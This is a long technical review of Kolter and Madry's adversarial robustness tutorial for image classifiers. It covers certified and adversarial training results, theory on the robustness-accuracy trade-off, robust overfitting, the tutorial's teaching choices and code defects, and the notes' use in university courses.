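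A hybrid method, CROWN-IBP, partly gets around the problem by starting with a tighter bound and switching to intervals during training.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Training on intervals alone restricts the network too much, and training on attacks alone leaves it impossible to certify in practice. Most recent methods combine the two. The simplest, MTL-IBP, minimises

α · (certified loss) + (1 − α) · (loss under PGD)

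If the certified loss is 3, the loss under PGD is 0.4 and α = 0.01, the combined loss is 0.426. The certified loss contributes only 0.03 of this, but it still matters because the gradient of a very loose bound can be large. Another method, SABR, uses PGD to find a damaging perturbation and computes intervals only for a small box around it, which keeps them narrow. TAPS applies intervals to the first part of the network and an attack to the second.

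None of these losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. The proof comes after training, usually from a branch-and-bound verifier. Separating the two works because training only has to make the network easy to verify.

Melis and colleagues changed the attack term. Their method, AD-CERT, first trains a teacher network adversarially. It then trains a second network of the same design to match, on attacked images, the teacher's probabilities on clean ones. An interval term keeps the bounds tight. On TinyImageNet they varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05. Lowering α made the network more accurate and at first increased the share of images they could certify, but below a certain point that share fell sharply.

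### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Recent papers report certified accuracy, which is 100% minus the certified error. Melis and colleagues compared their 2026 results with the best earlier ones. The figures for intervals, SABR and MTL-IBP come from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that retuned older methods:

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
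| Intervals | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

Mixing attacks with bounds raised certified accuracy over intervals alone by about nine percentage points at 2/255 and about half a point at 8/255. The 2018 network of Gowal and colleagues already had a certified accuracy of 32.04% at 8/255, so eight years of work on ReLU networks added less than four points.

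Kaulen and colleagues reached the same conclusion after tuning each method with 300 trials per benchmark. At 8/255, plain interval training achieved 35.35% certified and 50.98% clean accuracy, close to the newer methods. They also criticise the common practice of choosing settings on the test set. When they instead chose settings on images held out from the training data, the results were almost always worse. Some of that drop may come from training on fewer images, but the published figures are probably somewhat too high.

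The best networks on the RobustBench leaderboard withstand known attacks on more than 73% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, but they are far larger and train on far more data. Melis and colleagues' teacher and student are a fairer comparison because they share an architecture. At 8/255, the teacher had 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack, but robustness was not proved for any of the ten images tested. The student had 53.69% clean accuracy, 36.69% under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified. Certified training left little uncertainty about the student's robustness but lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points.

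SortNet leads at 8/255 because it replaces the usual layers with ones that limit how much the scores can change. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no score changes by more than ε either, so a single forward pass proves an image safe when the top two scores differ by more than 2ε. Most work on these networks, called 1-Lipschitz, uses the ℓ2 norm, for which *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to networks with one to two billion parameters. Brau and colleagues warn that software errors can invalidate the mathematical guarantee. In the reference code for GloRo, another method of this kind, researchers found exploitable errors that led it to certify unsafe images.

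### Randomized smoothing

The main alternative missing from the notes is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019. It makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, classifies them with an ordinary network and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability at least p, no perturbation with ℓ2 length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change it, where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32. The method works with any network, however large, but p has to be estimated by sampling. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 10,000 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image and accepts a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is then only about 0.8 even if the network classifies all 10,000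 copies the same way, whereas changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74.

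## What worst-case training costs and brings

In the last part of the tutorial, Madry asked how models trained on the worst case differ from ordinary ones. His and Kolter's slides list three drawbacks: training is harder and needs larger networks, it may need more data, and it may lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. The slides give one benefit, that the models become "more semantically meaningful". Two 2018 papers that Madry co-wrote supply the theorems and most of the evidence. At the end of *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, Kolter and Madry promised a chapter on the benefits, but they never added it.

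### One example or a hundred

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide network on PGD examples from CIFAR-10. It classified nearly all the attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of the attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so mainly its robustness failed to generalise. They asked whether a better training method could close this gap with the same data, and studied a case simple enough for the question to be answered exactly.

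There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and an example of class y is

x = y·θ* + σ·z

Here θ* is an unknown vector of d numbers with Euclidean length √d, z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, and σ sets the noise level. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow with the dimension, up to a constant times d^(1/4). They proved that a single training example (x, y) is then enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% error, using the weights w = y·x.

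Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ* is 1 or −1, and σ = 5. Each weight is the right number plus noise five times as large, and only about 58% of the weights have the right sign. The noise mostly cancels over 10,000 coordinates. The margin on a new example averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

An ℓ∞ adversary lowers the margin of any linear classifier by ε‖w‖₁. The noise in the weights does not cancel in this sum because the sum uses their absolute values, which here total about 40,700. With ε = 0.25, the adversary removes about 10,200, the whole average margin, and the classifier is wrong about half the time. Averaging 25 training examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1. The attack then removes only about 2,900, and the classifier is both accurate and robust.

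The number of examples needed to reduce the noise to a given level grows with σ², and so with √d. If d rises to 100 million and σ to 50, one example still gives an accurate classifier, but it takes just over 100 examples to make the average margin under attack positive.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm does much better than averaging. With fewer than ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant factor, every algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 1/2, no better than always giving the same answer. Averaging succeeds with about ε²√d examples, so the two bounds differ only by the logarithm. The proof needs only one perturbation per class, chosen without looking at the classifier, which fits the observation that adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

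Their other model has features that are either 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust. A classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values needs only one example, because rounding undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. MNIST is similar, since most of its pixels are nearly black or white. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding such a rounding layer to an MNIST network gave almost the best known robustness at ε = 0.1. The good results in the notes therefore depend heavily on the choice of dataset.

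### Weak features that add up

In the Gaussian model, enough data gives a classifier that is both accurate and robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which no amount of data gives such a classifier.

Each example has one strong feature, which equals the label y (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has many weak features, say 10,000, each of which is 0.03·y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03·y and a standard deviation of 0.01. That average has the same sign as y about 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier will rely on it.

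An adversary with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature from 0.03·y to −0.03·y, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 barely affects the strong feature, whose values are 1 and −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no combination of the features avoids this. In this example, a classifier with a clean error of at most δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, because the attack makes an ordinary example look exactly like a rare one of the opposite class. The rare examples are the 5% of clean examples on which the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must go with the weak features on at least four fifths of these. An attack on any of the other 95% leaves the strong feature right but makes the weak ones wrong, so the classifier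 gives the wrong answer at least four times in five.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on real images improved clean accuracy when training data were scarce, particularly on MNIST. With the full datasets it lowered clean accuracy, and by more when ε was larger. This contradicts a popular view of adversarial training as the ultimate form of data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images to make a model generalise better).

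### Gradients that people can read

The evidence for the benefit was visual. Tsipras and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each input pixel, for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet, and displayed the gradients as pictures. The pictures looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones they followed edges and other parts of the object that a person would consider relevant.

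They then ran PGD with a much larger ε than in training. Attacks on an ordinary network produced a noisy version of the original photograph, whereas attacks on a robust one produced something like a picture of another class. Madry's slides show a photograph changing into a bird or a primate. Their explanation is that people ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them too has to use features closer to the ones people use.

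These are a few pictures judged by eye, with no measure of how often people would agree, and Tsipras and colleagues called the gradient experiments "only exploratory". In *Machine Learning*, a later lecture, Madry gave a stronger argument that ordinary networks rely on features people cannot see. The experiment has three steps:

1. Perturb each training photograph slightly towards another class, for example a dog towards "cat".
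2. Label the perturbed photograph with that other class.
3. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

Every training label looks wrong to a person, yet the new network classified 78% of CIFAR-10's dogs and cats correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also distinguish real cats from real dogs. Madry calls these patterns non-robust features, and they correspond in photographs to the weak features in the theorem. In the same lecture, he used a single robust classifier and gradient descent to fill in missing parts of photographs and sharpen blurred ones.

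The resemblance to human vision is limited. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network's confidence in a chosen class exceeded 90%. They estimated that, for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, such images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a narrower range of images, as Tsipras and colleagues would have expected. But even the most robust confidently accepted vastly more images than people would, and only a few of their classes came close to human perception. The 90% threshold is demanding for robust networks, whose confidence is typically only 60% to 70% on photographs they classify correctly.

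### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks can usually train for as long as their makers like without getting worse on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this is not true of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the error under a ten-step PGD attack fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on the attacked training images kept falling. The same happened on every dataset they tried:

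| Dataset and ε | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

TRADES, a leading variant of adversarial training, had a published robust error of 43.4%, which the field regarded as a substantial advance over plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on stopping early. When they trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 43.2%, about the same as TRADES at its best. They reached similar conclusions about almost all the other improvements of the previous two years. The 43.2% should be treated with some caution, because they picked the stopping point on the test set.

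They also tried penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation, but none by itself beat early stopping, except for adding unlabelled images to the training data. That sometimes gave a more robust network, although the results fluctuated. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' suspicion that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few.

### CIFAR-10 since the tutorial

Kolter and Madry ended the notes with a warning about moving beyond MNIST. At the time, the best known networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 had a robust error of 55% against known attacks, and the best provable error was above 70%. Accuracy under attack has since risen a great deal, largely because of more data, but certified accuracy has improved only modestly.

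One early gain came from unlabelled photographs. An old copy of the RobustBench leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, lists the 2019 paper "Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" at 59.53% robust accuracy. Researchers then turned to image generators, which can supply a practically unlimited number of new training pictures. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues measured the effect by varying the share of generated images in training. Raising that share from zero to 90% increased their network's clean accuracy from 77.16% to 94.40% and its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack from 56.85% to 73.77%. Vision transformers need more data than convolutional networks, so the benefit is probably smaller for other designs.

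The generated images also seem to have prevented robust overfitting here. Wu and colleagues kept the last checkpoint instead of the best one, and longer training still helped.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the loss:

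L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E fall as the generated images become more realistic. With realistic images, the formula implies that N and D should increase at about the same rate. A network designed this way beat the previous record holder with the same training compute and less than a third of its size. A larger run, which drew 500 million training samples from 300 million generated images and the real ones, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

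| Training data and year | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, Madry and colleagues, 2017 | about 87% | 44.04% |
| Unlabelled photographs added, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Generated images, best network of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Generated images, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Generated images, Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The generators were trained on CIFAR-10's training images, so they could not add facts about the world that those images lacked. The original 50,000 images must therefore have contained enough information for far more than 45% robust accuracy, and adversarial training had failed to extract it. Schmidt and colleagues were right that more training examples would help, but the theorem's absolute limit on what any method can learn did not cause the low robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2018.

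Which network now leads depends on which attacks the ranking counts. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) compared the 98 CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench for this ε by their accuracy under AutoAttack alone, which puts the MeanSparse network first. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first, and that network does lead if the ranking also counts the adapted attack on MeanSparse.

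The way MeanSparse works explains why AutoAttack overestimated its robustness. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues took the network by Bartoldson and colleagues and, without retraining it, replaced every internal value close to its average with that average (*MeanSparse*, 2024). They meant to block small, uninformative variations that an attacker could exploit. But the output is constant within that range, so its gradient is zero and gives a gradient attack no guidance. The adapted attack bypassed this obstacle and eliminated the supposed gain of 1.57 points. The record under the best known attacks has therefore been 73.71% since 2024, unless the transformer by Wu and colleagues, which is not among Bunzel's 98 networks, also withstands adapted attacks.

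### When the attack changes the right answer

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90% even with unlimited data and computing. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. They suspected that the errors on the remaining 10% did not come from flaws in the networks.

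To check, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had got wrong. On average, the people classified about 64% of them correctly. Assuming they would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network.

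The panel had only three colleagues, so the match with the formula may be partly luck. Still, the invalid images are a serious problem for the usual benchmark. Madry and Kolter had argued that a model must cope with small norm perturbations in any case. That holds only if the perturbations leave the right answer unchanged, and a limit of 8/255 is apparently too large to ensure this on images of 32 by 32 pixels. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

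The same images are better evidence than the 2018 pictures that perturbations can be meaningful. An attack on a robust network, within the usual perturbation limit, can produce an image of a deer that people also see as a deer.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues proves only that a trade-off can exist. It applies to photographs only if they contain non-robust features that help with classification and the robust features are insufficient without them. The experiment with mislabelled dogs and cats is good evidence that useful non-robust features exist. It does not show that a classifier needs them, and people seem to recognise objects well without them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that machines beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using such features.

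*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) gives evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in 18 ImageNet networks. The more accurate a network was, the smaller the perturbation needed to fool it. On the paper's fitted curve, the required ℓ∞ size falls by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. But the paper compares ways of building accurate networks, so it doesn't settle whether someone aiming for both accuracy and robustness could achieve them.

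*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) makes the main case that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. In the theorem, the adversary can make a typical example of one class look exactly like a rare example of the other. The paper argues that standard image datasets are different, because images from different classes lie further apart than the adversary can move them. A classifier that changes its prediction only in the space between classes could then be both accurate and robust. The invalid images limit robust accuracy, but they do not refute this argument, because a classifier can fail on an attacked horse that looks like a deer and still classify every clean horse and deer correctly.

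Such a classifier exists, but training may not find it. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that, on average, their clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. The gap is smaller for the best robust networks. The one by Bartoldson and colleagues has 93.68% clean accuracy, while Bunzel's baseline for a slightly smaller network of the same family is 95.34%. This comparison somewhat favors the robust network, because it was trained on 300 million generated images, which might also improve an ordinary network.

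Wu and colleagues varied a setting in TRADES, also called β, that determines how much weight training gives to robustness compared with clean accuracy. Lowering it from 6 to 3 raised both clean accuracy, from 93.07% to 94.35%, and accuracy under AutoAttack, from 70.69% to 71.31%. Lowering it further to 2 raised clean accuracy to 95.21% but slightly reduced accuracy under AutoAttack, to 71.22%. For CIFAR-10, much of the loss of clean accuracy that Madry described in 2018 therefore came from the training methods and data of the time. The ImageNet results are less encouraging, since the ten most robust networks there are still about 13 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary one.

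## Teaching choices in the notes and notebooks

Kolter and Madry organised the notes around one formula and solved it for linear models before turning to networks. They taught attacks alongside proofs, put short programs next to the mathematics and ran nearly every experiment on MNIST. A reader can therefore get from a misclassified image of a pig to a certified network in four chapters. These choices leave gaps, mostly about real adversaries and unfamiliar defences.

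### One formula from start to finish

The min-max objective appears in the first chapter, and the third and fourth chapters each explain how to solve one half of it. When readers reach adversarial training, they already have a working attack to put inside the training loop. When they later encounter a new method, they can ask which half it approximates and whether it gives a lower or an upper bound.

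Madry taught the subject in a different order at MIT. *Science of Deep Learning* (Daskalakis and Madry, 2018) outlines a course in which robustness is the third of five modules, after optimization and generative models. Madry and colleagues start their lecture notes with the threats to a system during training, use and deployment. They then introduce the perturbation set, show that linear models are vulnerable too, and warn that researchers keep breaking improvised defences, often very quickly. They present the min-max formula only after this, as a principled alternative. They also cover the outer minimization before the inner maximization, so Danskin's theorem comes before PGD.

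Students in the MIT lecture have a better reason to want the formula, because they hear about failed defences first. The order in the notes is easier for readers working alone, because each step uses only tools they have already built. The MIT lecture also shows that small networks can fail to learn from PGD examples while larger ones succeed. The fourth chapter does not show this, because Kolter and Madry use a single network design for ordinary and adversarial training.

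### Choosing an adversary

The formula requires a perturbation set but does not show how to choose one. In *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, Kolter and Madry admit that it is hard to define an adversary's "power", and they advise extra care when testing against "realistic" adversaries but do not describe one. A student who finishes the chapter can attack a network at ε = 0.1 but has no method for deciding whether 0.1, or any norm, suits an application.

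The University of Cagliari's *Machine Learning Security* (2024) puts this problem first:

| Kolter and Madry's notes | Madry's MIT lecture | University of Cagliari |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max formula | Threats to training, use and deployment | Threat modelling |
| Linear models | Perturbation sets, linear models | Attacks on trained models |
| Attacks, exact solutions, bounds | Failed defences, min-max formula | Certified defences (guest lecture) |
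| Adversarial and certified training | FGSM, PGD, results of adversarial training | Poisoning, privacy, explanations, malware |

In *Threat Modeling and Overview of Attacks on AI*, the course's instructor, Biggio (2021), has students describe the adversary's goal, knowledge and capability before they look for the best attack. The goal may be to get a bad input past the system, to make the system useless for everyone else, or to extract private information. The adversary may know anything from every parameter to little more than the system's decisions. Capability covers what the adversary can change and what has to stay intact. For example, a spam message must still be readable, and malware must still run.

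Biggio's first example is a linear spam filter that adds up points for words and blocks any message scoring above 5. "Buy" is worth 1 point and "viagra" 5, so a message containing both scores 6. If the spammer adds "conference" (−2) and "meeting" (−3), the score falls to 1 and the message gets through. As in the notes' linear chapter, the adversary uses the weights to choose the changes that lower the score most. But the perturbation set is very different, because words are either present or absent, and the spammer can add innocent ones freely but cannot delete the advertisement. Someone who had learned from the notes could easily solve this problem once it was formulated mathematically, but would have had no practice in doing that step.

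Biggio also plots accuracy against the size of the perturbation, because one classifier can be more accurate under small perturbations and another under large ones. Kolter and Madry run all the attacks in their fourth chapter at ε = 0.1. Their attack functions take ε as an argument, so a reader could plot this curve with a short loop over values of ε.

Kolter and Madry's all-knowing adversary is still a sensible starting point, since a defence should not depend on secrecy. Biggio teaches the same principle but recommends testing under several levels of knowledge and capability, because testing against an omnipotent adversary shows little about how a system copes with constrained ones. When Gu adapted the tutorial for a lecture in 2021, he added a topic on attacks possible in the physical world.

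### Attacking an unfamiliar defence

In the min-max formula, the adversary moves second and always finds the best move. The search for that move appears only as "max" in the notation, but a person testing a defence has to carry it out, and how to do so depends on the defence.

Suppose someone protects a photo classifier by rounding every pixel to one of eight evenly spaced brightness levels. The slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so the notebook's PGD function receives a gradient of zero for every pixel. Because the sign of zero is zero, δ stays at its starting point, and the program reports the clean error as the error under attack. But with ε = 8/255 and evenly spread brightness values, the adversary could push about 44% of the pixels into a neighbouring level, changing each one's rounded value by 1/7, more than four times ε. The tester could find such a perturbation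 by leaving out the rounding when computing gradients, much as the adapted attack on MeanSparse replaced the operation that blocked its gradients.

On MNIST, a defence that rounds pixels to black or white would produce the same reassuring output at ε = 0.1, and the result would be roughly right, because few pixels are close enough to the midpoint for the adversary to flip them. A tester can distinguish the two cases only by examining the defence.

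Biggio teaches this with real cases. In 2004 spammers started putting their text into pictures, which filters did not read. Biggio's laboratory wrote a plug-in that recognised the letters. The spammers then distorted the letters so that only people could read them, and the laboratory wrote another plug-in to detect the distortion. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested detectors of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack worked on half of the files with a linear detector but on only 0.025% with a nonlinear one, and they attributed the difference to the nonlinearity. Biggio then shows a gradient attack from the same year that fools the same type of nonlinear classifier by making a few changes to handwritten digits. The PDF detector may therefore have done well because the attack on it was weak.

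Four of the eleven papers on the University of Cagliari's reading list are about testing or breaking defences. In his slides for a lecture at MIT, Madry tells students to use public challenges, several attacks adapted to the defence and, where feasible, formal verification.

Kolter and Madry deserve credit for repeatedly warning readers not to trust a single attack. Right after reporting an error of 2.8% under PGD, they urge readers to be "very very careful". They then try other attacks, ask what would happen if someone invented a better optimiser, and suggest putting the model online for others to break. However, the model holds up in every test in the chapter, and one test was weaker than they intended because of a wrong step size. They mention that other defences have "(in)famously" failed but never demonstrate such a failure.

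The training function takes the attack as an argument, so readers can change one word to train a network on `fgsm`, then test it with `pgd_linf`. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with FGSM failed completely under PGD.

### Starting with linear models

The MIT lecture has only a short derivation for linear models, to show that adversarial examples are not unique to deep networks. Kolter and Madry give linear models a whole chapter, including robust training and an experiment. Readers therefore solve the complete min-max problem once, with formulas they can check by hand, before they have to rely on approximations.

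The experiment is also easy to repeat. A reader who posted notes on the tutorial to the Chinese programming site CSDN reports that the worst perturbation raised the linear classifier's error from 0.04% to about 85%. After robust training, the error was about 0.3% on clean images and at most 2.5% under attack. These figures are close to those from Zhang's rerun after correcting its wrong denominator.

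With a linear model, one step finds the worst perturbation, and the same formula proves that nothing worse exists. Readers therefore never see an attack fail where a better one would succeed. This is the normal difficulty with networks, and readers who keep treating FGSM as the worst case will overestimate robustness. A second small example, such as a classifier with one pixel and one ReLU, would have made the difference clear before the chapter on networks.

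### Attacks and proofs side by side

Teaching lower bounds, exact solutions and upper bounds together is probably the best choice in the notes. Readers learn early that a failed attack does not prove a network is robust, and at the end of the fourth chapter they can bound a network's worst-case error on the test set from below and above. The MIT lecture covers only attacks and adversarial training, so its students see only lower bounds.

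Some readers nevertheless seem to lose interest or get lost when they reach the proofs. Zhang reduced exact solutions and convex relaxations to two lines on a slide headed "Extensions" and named certified training as an option without explaining how it works. The CSDN reader described FGSM, PGD and two objectives for targeted attacks, then left a placeholder for the next item, commenting that it was hard to understand. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Robustness* (mythrandire, 2020), by a teacher at Columbia, uses selected code from the notes in a shorter introduction to adversarial examples and adversarial training. Madry and Kolter had promised in the NeurIPS abstract to emphasize verification.

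Three people are too few to show that the proofs are badly taught, and Zhang and the Columbia teacher may have had little time. Their materials also don't measure learning, which would require testing what students can do after working through the notebooks, ideally against students who learned the subject another way. Still, the proofs are harder than PGD. PGD needs little beyond the backpropagation that a reader already knows from training networks, while the proofs bring in integer programming and linear relaxations. Their benefit is also less obvious, because the certified network makes more mistakes than the adversarially trained one on every measurement except the proven bound.

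### Short programs beside the mathematics

The notebook's adversarial training loop adds one line to the ordinary loop to compute δ and changes another to feed the network `X+delta` instead of `X`. Seeing these two changes makes the idea clearer than a long explanation would. The function containing the loop takes the attack as an argument, so each extra test of the robust network takes only one call.

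The short code examples omit details that matter in other settings. The PGD function returns the last perturbation it reached, even if an earlier one had a higher loss, and it lets pixels go outside the valid range. The loops never switch the network between training and evaluation mode. This is harmless for the networks in the fourth chapter, but with batch normalisation, the prediction for one test image would depend on the other images in its batch. The ResNet50 example in the introduction does make the switch, but a reader who copies the later loops to a larger network has to remember to add it.

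The fourth chapter's code also has plain defects:

| Code | Defect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| `epoch_robust_err` | Two calls use this name, but the function shown is `epoch_robust_bound` | The calls stop with an error |
| `epoch_robust_bound` | A later definition reuses the name and returns two numbers instead of one | Results depend on the order in which a reader runs the cells |
| `robust_bound_error` | It uses `bounds` without computing it | It would normally stop with an error, but nothing calls it |
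| `draw_loss` | It computes a second gradient direction, then overwrites it with a random one | Wasted computation |
| `draw_loss` | The chapter does not show the imports for its plotting and array libraries | It stops with an error unless the reader adds them |
| `pgd_linf` | Its description says that it constructs FGSM examples | Possible confusion |

Changing the name in the two calls fixes the first defect. The third needs one extra line, `bounds = bound_propagation(model, initial_bound)`. The chapter prints results for both calls to `epoch_robust_err`, so Kolter and Madry presumably had a working function of that name and renamed it afterwards.

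None of these defects changes the chapter's conclusions. A missing name does little harm because the program stops and the reader looks for the cause. The wrong step size in the attack test is worse because the program runs normally and prints a plausible number.

### MNIST throughout

Adversarial training is so slow that readers almost need a small dataset to run everything themselves. MNIST lets them train a robust network, attack it in several ways and then train a certified one without expensive hardware.

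MNIST results alone would give a badly misleading picture of the state of research in 2018. Madry's MIT lecture slides put robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at 89% for MNIST with ε = 0.3, 47% for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, and 4% for ImageNet with ε = 16/255. The perturbation limits differ, so the figures are not a clean comparison of the datasets.

Kolter and Madry call the robust network's lower clean error "an artifact of the MNIST data set", and near the end they write that for large problems "we are nowhere close to building robust models that can match standard models". They also point out that their network designs come from ordinary training and are probably not the best for robust training. These warnings were right, and the one about large problems still holds for ImageNet.

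The placement of the warnings weakens them. The remark about the artifact is in brackets, just before Kolter and Madry say the result looks like "a resounding success", and the longer warning comes after all the experiments. By then the reader has seen adversarial training improve both error rates, which is the opposite of what usually happens on photographs.

A small experiment on photographs would have helped Kolter and Madry's linear chapter, and it need not have taken much computation. *Adversarial examples and human-ML alignment* (Santurkar and Tsipras, 2020), a tutorial from Madry's group, uses a linear classifier on just two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and cats, to save computation.

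### The unfinished draft

On their closing slide at NeurIPS, Madry and Kolter described the notes as a "work in progress", and the fourth chapter still reads like a draft. Two of its sentences are unfinished. One, just after Kolter and Madry say that an important point is worth repeating, ends at "if we train an empirically". They were probably about to repeat that the bound is useless for an adversarially trained network but useful for a network trained on the bound. The other ends before its noun, at "particularly easy to create robust". Elsewhere they write that the trainer chooses the parameters in the "outer maximization" when they mean the outer minimization, which could easily confuse a newcomer who is still learning which player does what.

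The promised next chapter, on the benefits of robust models, seems never to have appeared. Zhang's September 2020 deck covers four chapters, and the web page *Adversarial Robustness Tutorial Link* lists the same four, ending with adversarial training. The last part of Madry and Kolter's slides outlines the missing material.

Santurkar and Tsipras's tutorial is the closest thing to a replacement, although they do not present it as one. They base it on three 2019 papers about what robust and non-robust networks learn from images. They ask more of the reader than Kolter and Madry do in the fourth chapter, which has complete code and suggestions for further tests but no exercises. Santurkar and Tsipras provide separate notebooks for exercises and solutions. In one exercise, students choose the target class, perturbation size, number of steps and step size for an attack, and can try writing the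 PGD function themselves.

Another exercise is a small version of the experiment with mislabelled dogs and cats, using airplanes, cats and a linear classifier. Before training the new classifier, the notebook has students work out what rule a person would learn from the altered pictures and how accurate that person would be on the original test images. A person would learn to swap the two names and get nearly everything wrong, which gives students a prediction to compare with the classifier's result. The textbook *Adversarial Learning and Secure AI* also has end-of-chapter questions, along with programming projects that get harder through the book.

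## Use in university courses

Between 2020 and 2025, teachers at six universities used material from Kolter and Madry's tutorial or notes in their courses. Most took a few pictures or slides about attacks. One, at Umeå University in Sweden, built a whole lecture on the tutorial, and another, at Columbia, adapted the code. This count comes only from public course pages and slides. Nobody has surveyed machine-learning courses for their use of the notes, so the true number is probably higher.

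### The authors' own courses

Kolter and Madry had already taught much of the tutorial's material to students. In spring 2018, Kolter lectured on attacks, robust optimization and provable defences in the Carnegie Mellon course 15-780, Graduate Artificial Intelligence (Kolter and Procaccia, 2018), drawing partly on joint work with Eric Wong. On March 14, nearly nine months before the tutorial, Madry taught the min-max formula, Danskin's theorem, FGSM and PGD in the MIT course 6.883, Science of Deep Learning.

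The MIT lecture notes, *Lecture 11* (Madry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), overlap heavily with the tutorial, but the lecture came first, so they are not a case of adoption. Andrew Ilyas and Dimitris Tsipras, two of Madry's co-authors, revised the notes in 2019 or later, judging by a 2019 paper in the bibliography. The revised version recommends the tutorial's website as supplementary reading, which is the only clear sign of reuse.

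### A whole lecture at Umeå

Zonghua Gu taught adversarial robustness at Umeå in a course on autonomous vehicles. Gu's 2021 slides, *L4.2 Adversarial Robustness*, keep the tutorial's division of the inner maximization into attacks, exact solutions and relaxations. They also keep the three mock commandments and Madry and Kolter's invitation to "add the perturbation you need here". Small worked examples, including one on interval bounds, make the slides easier to follow.

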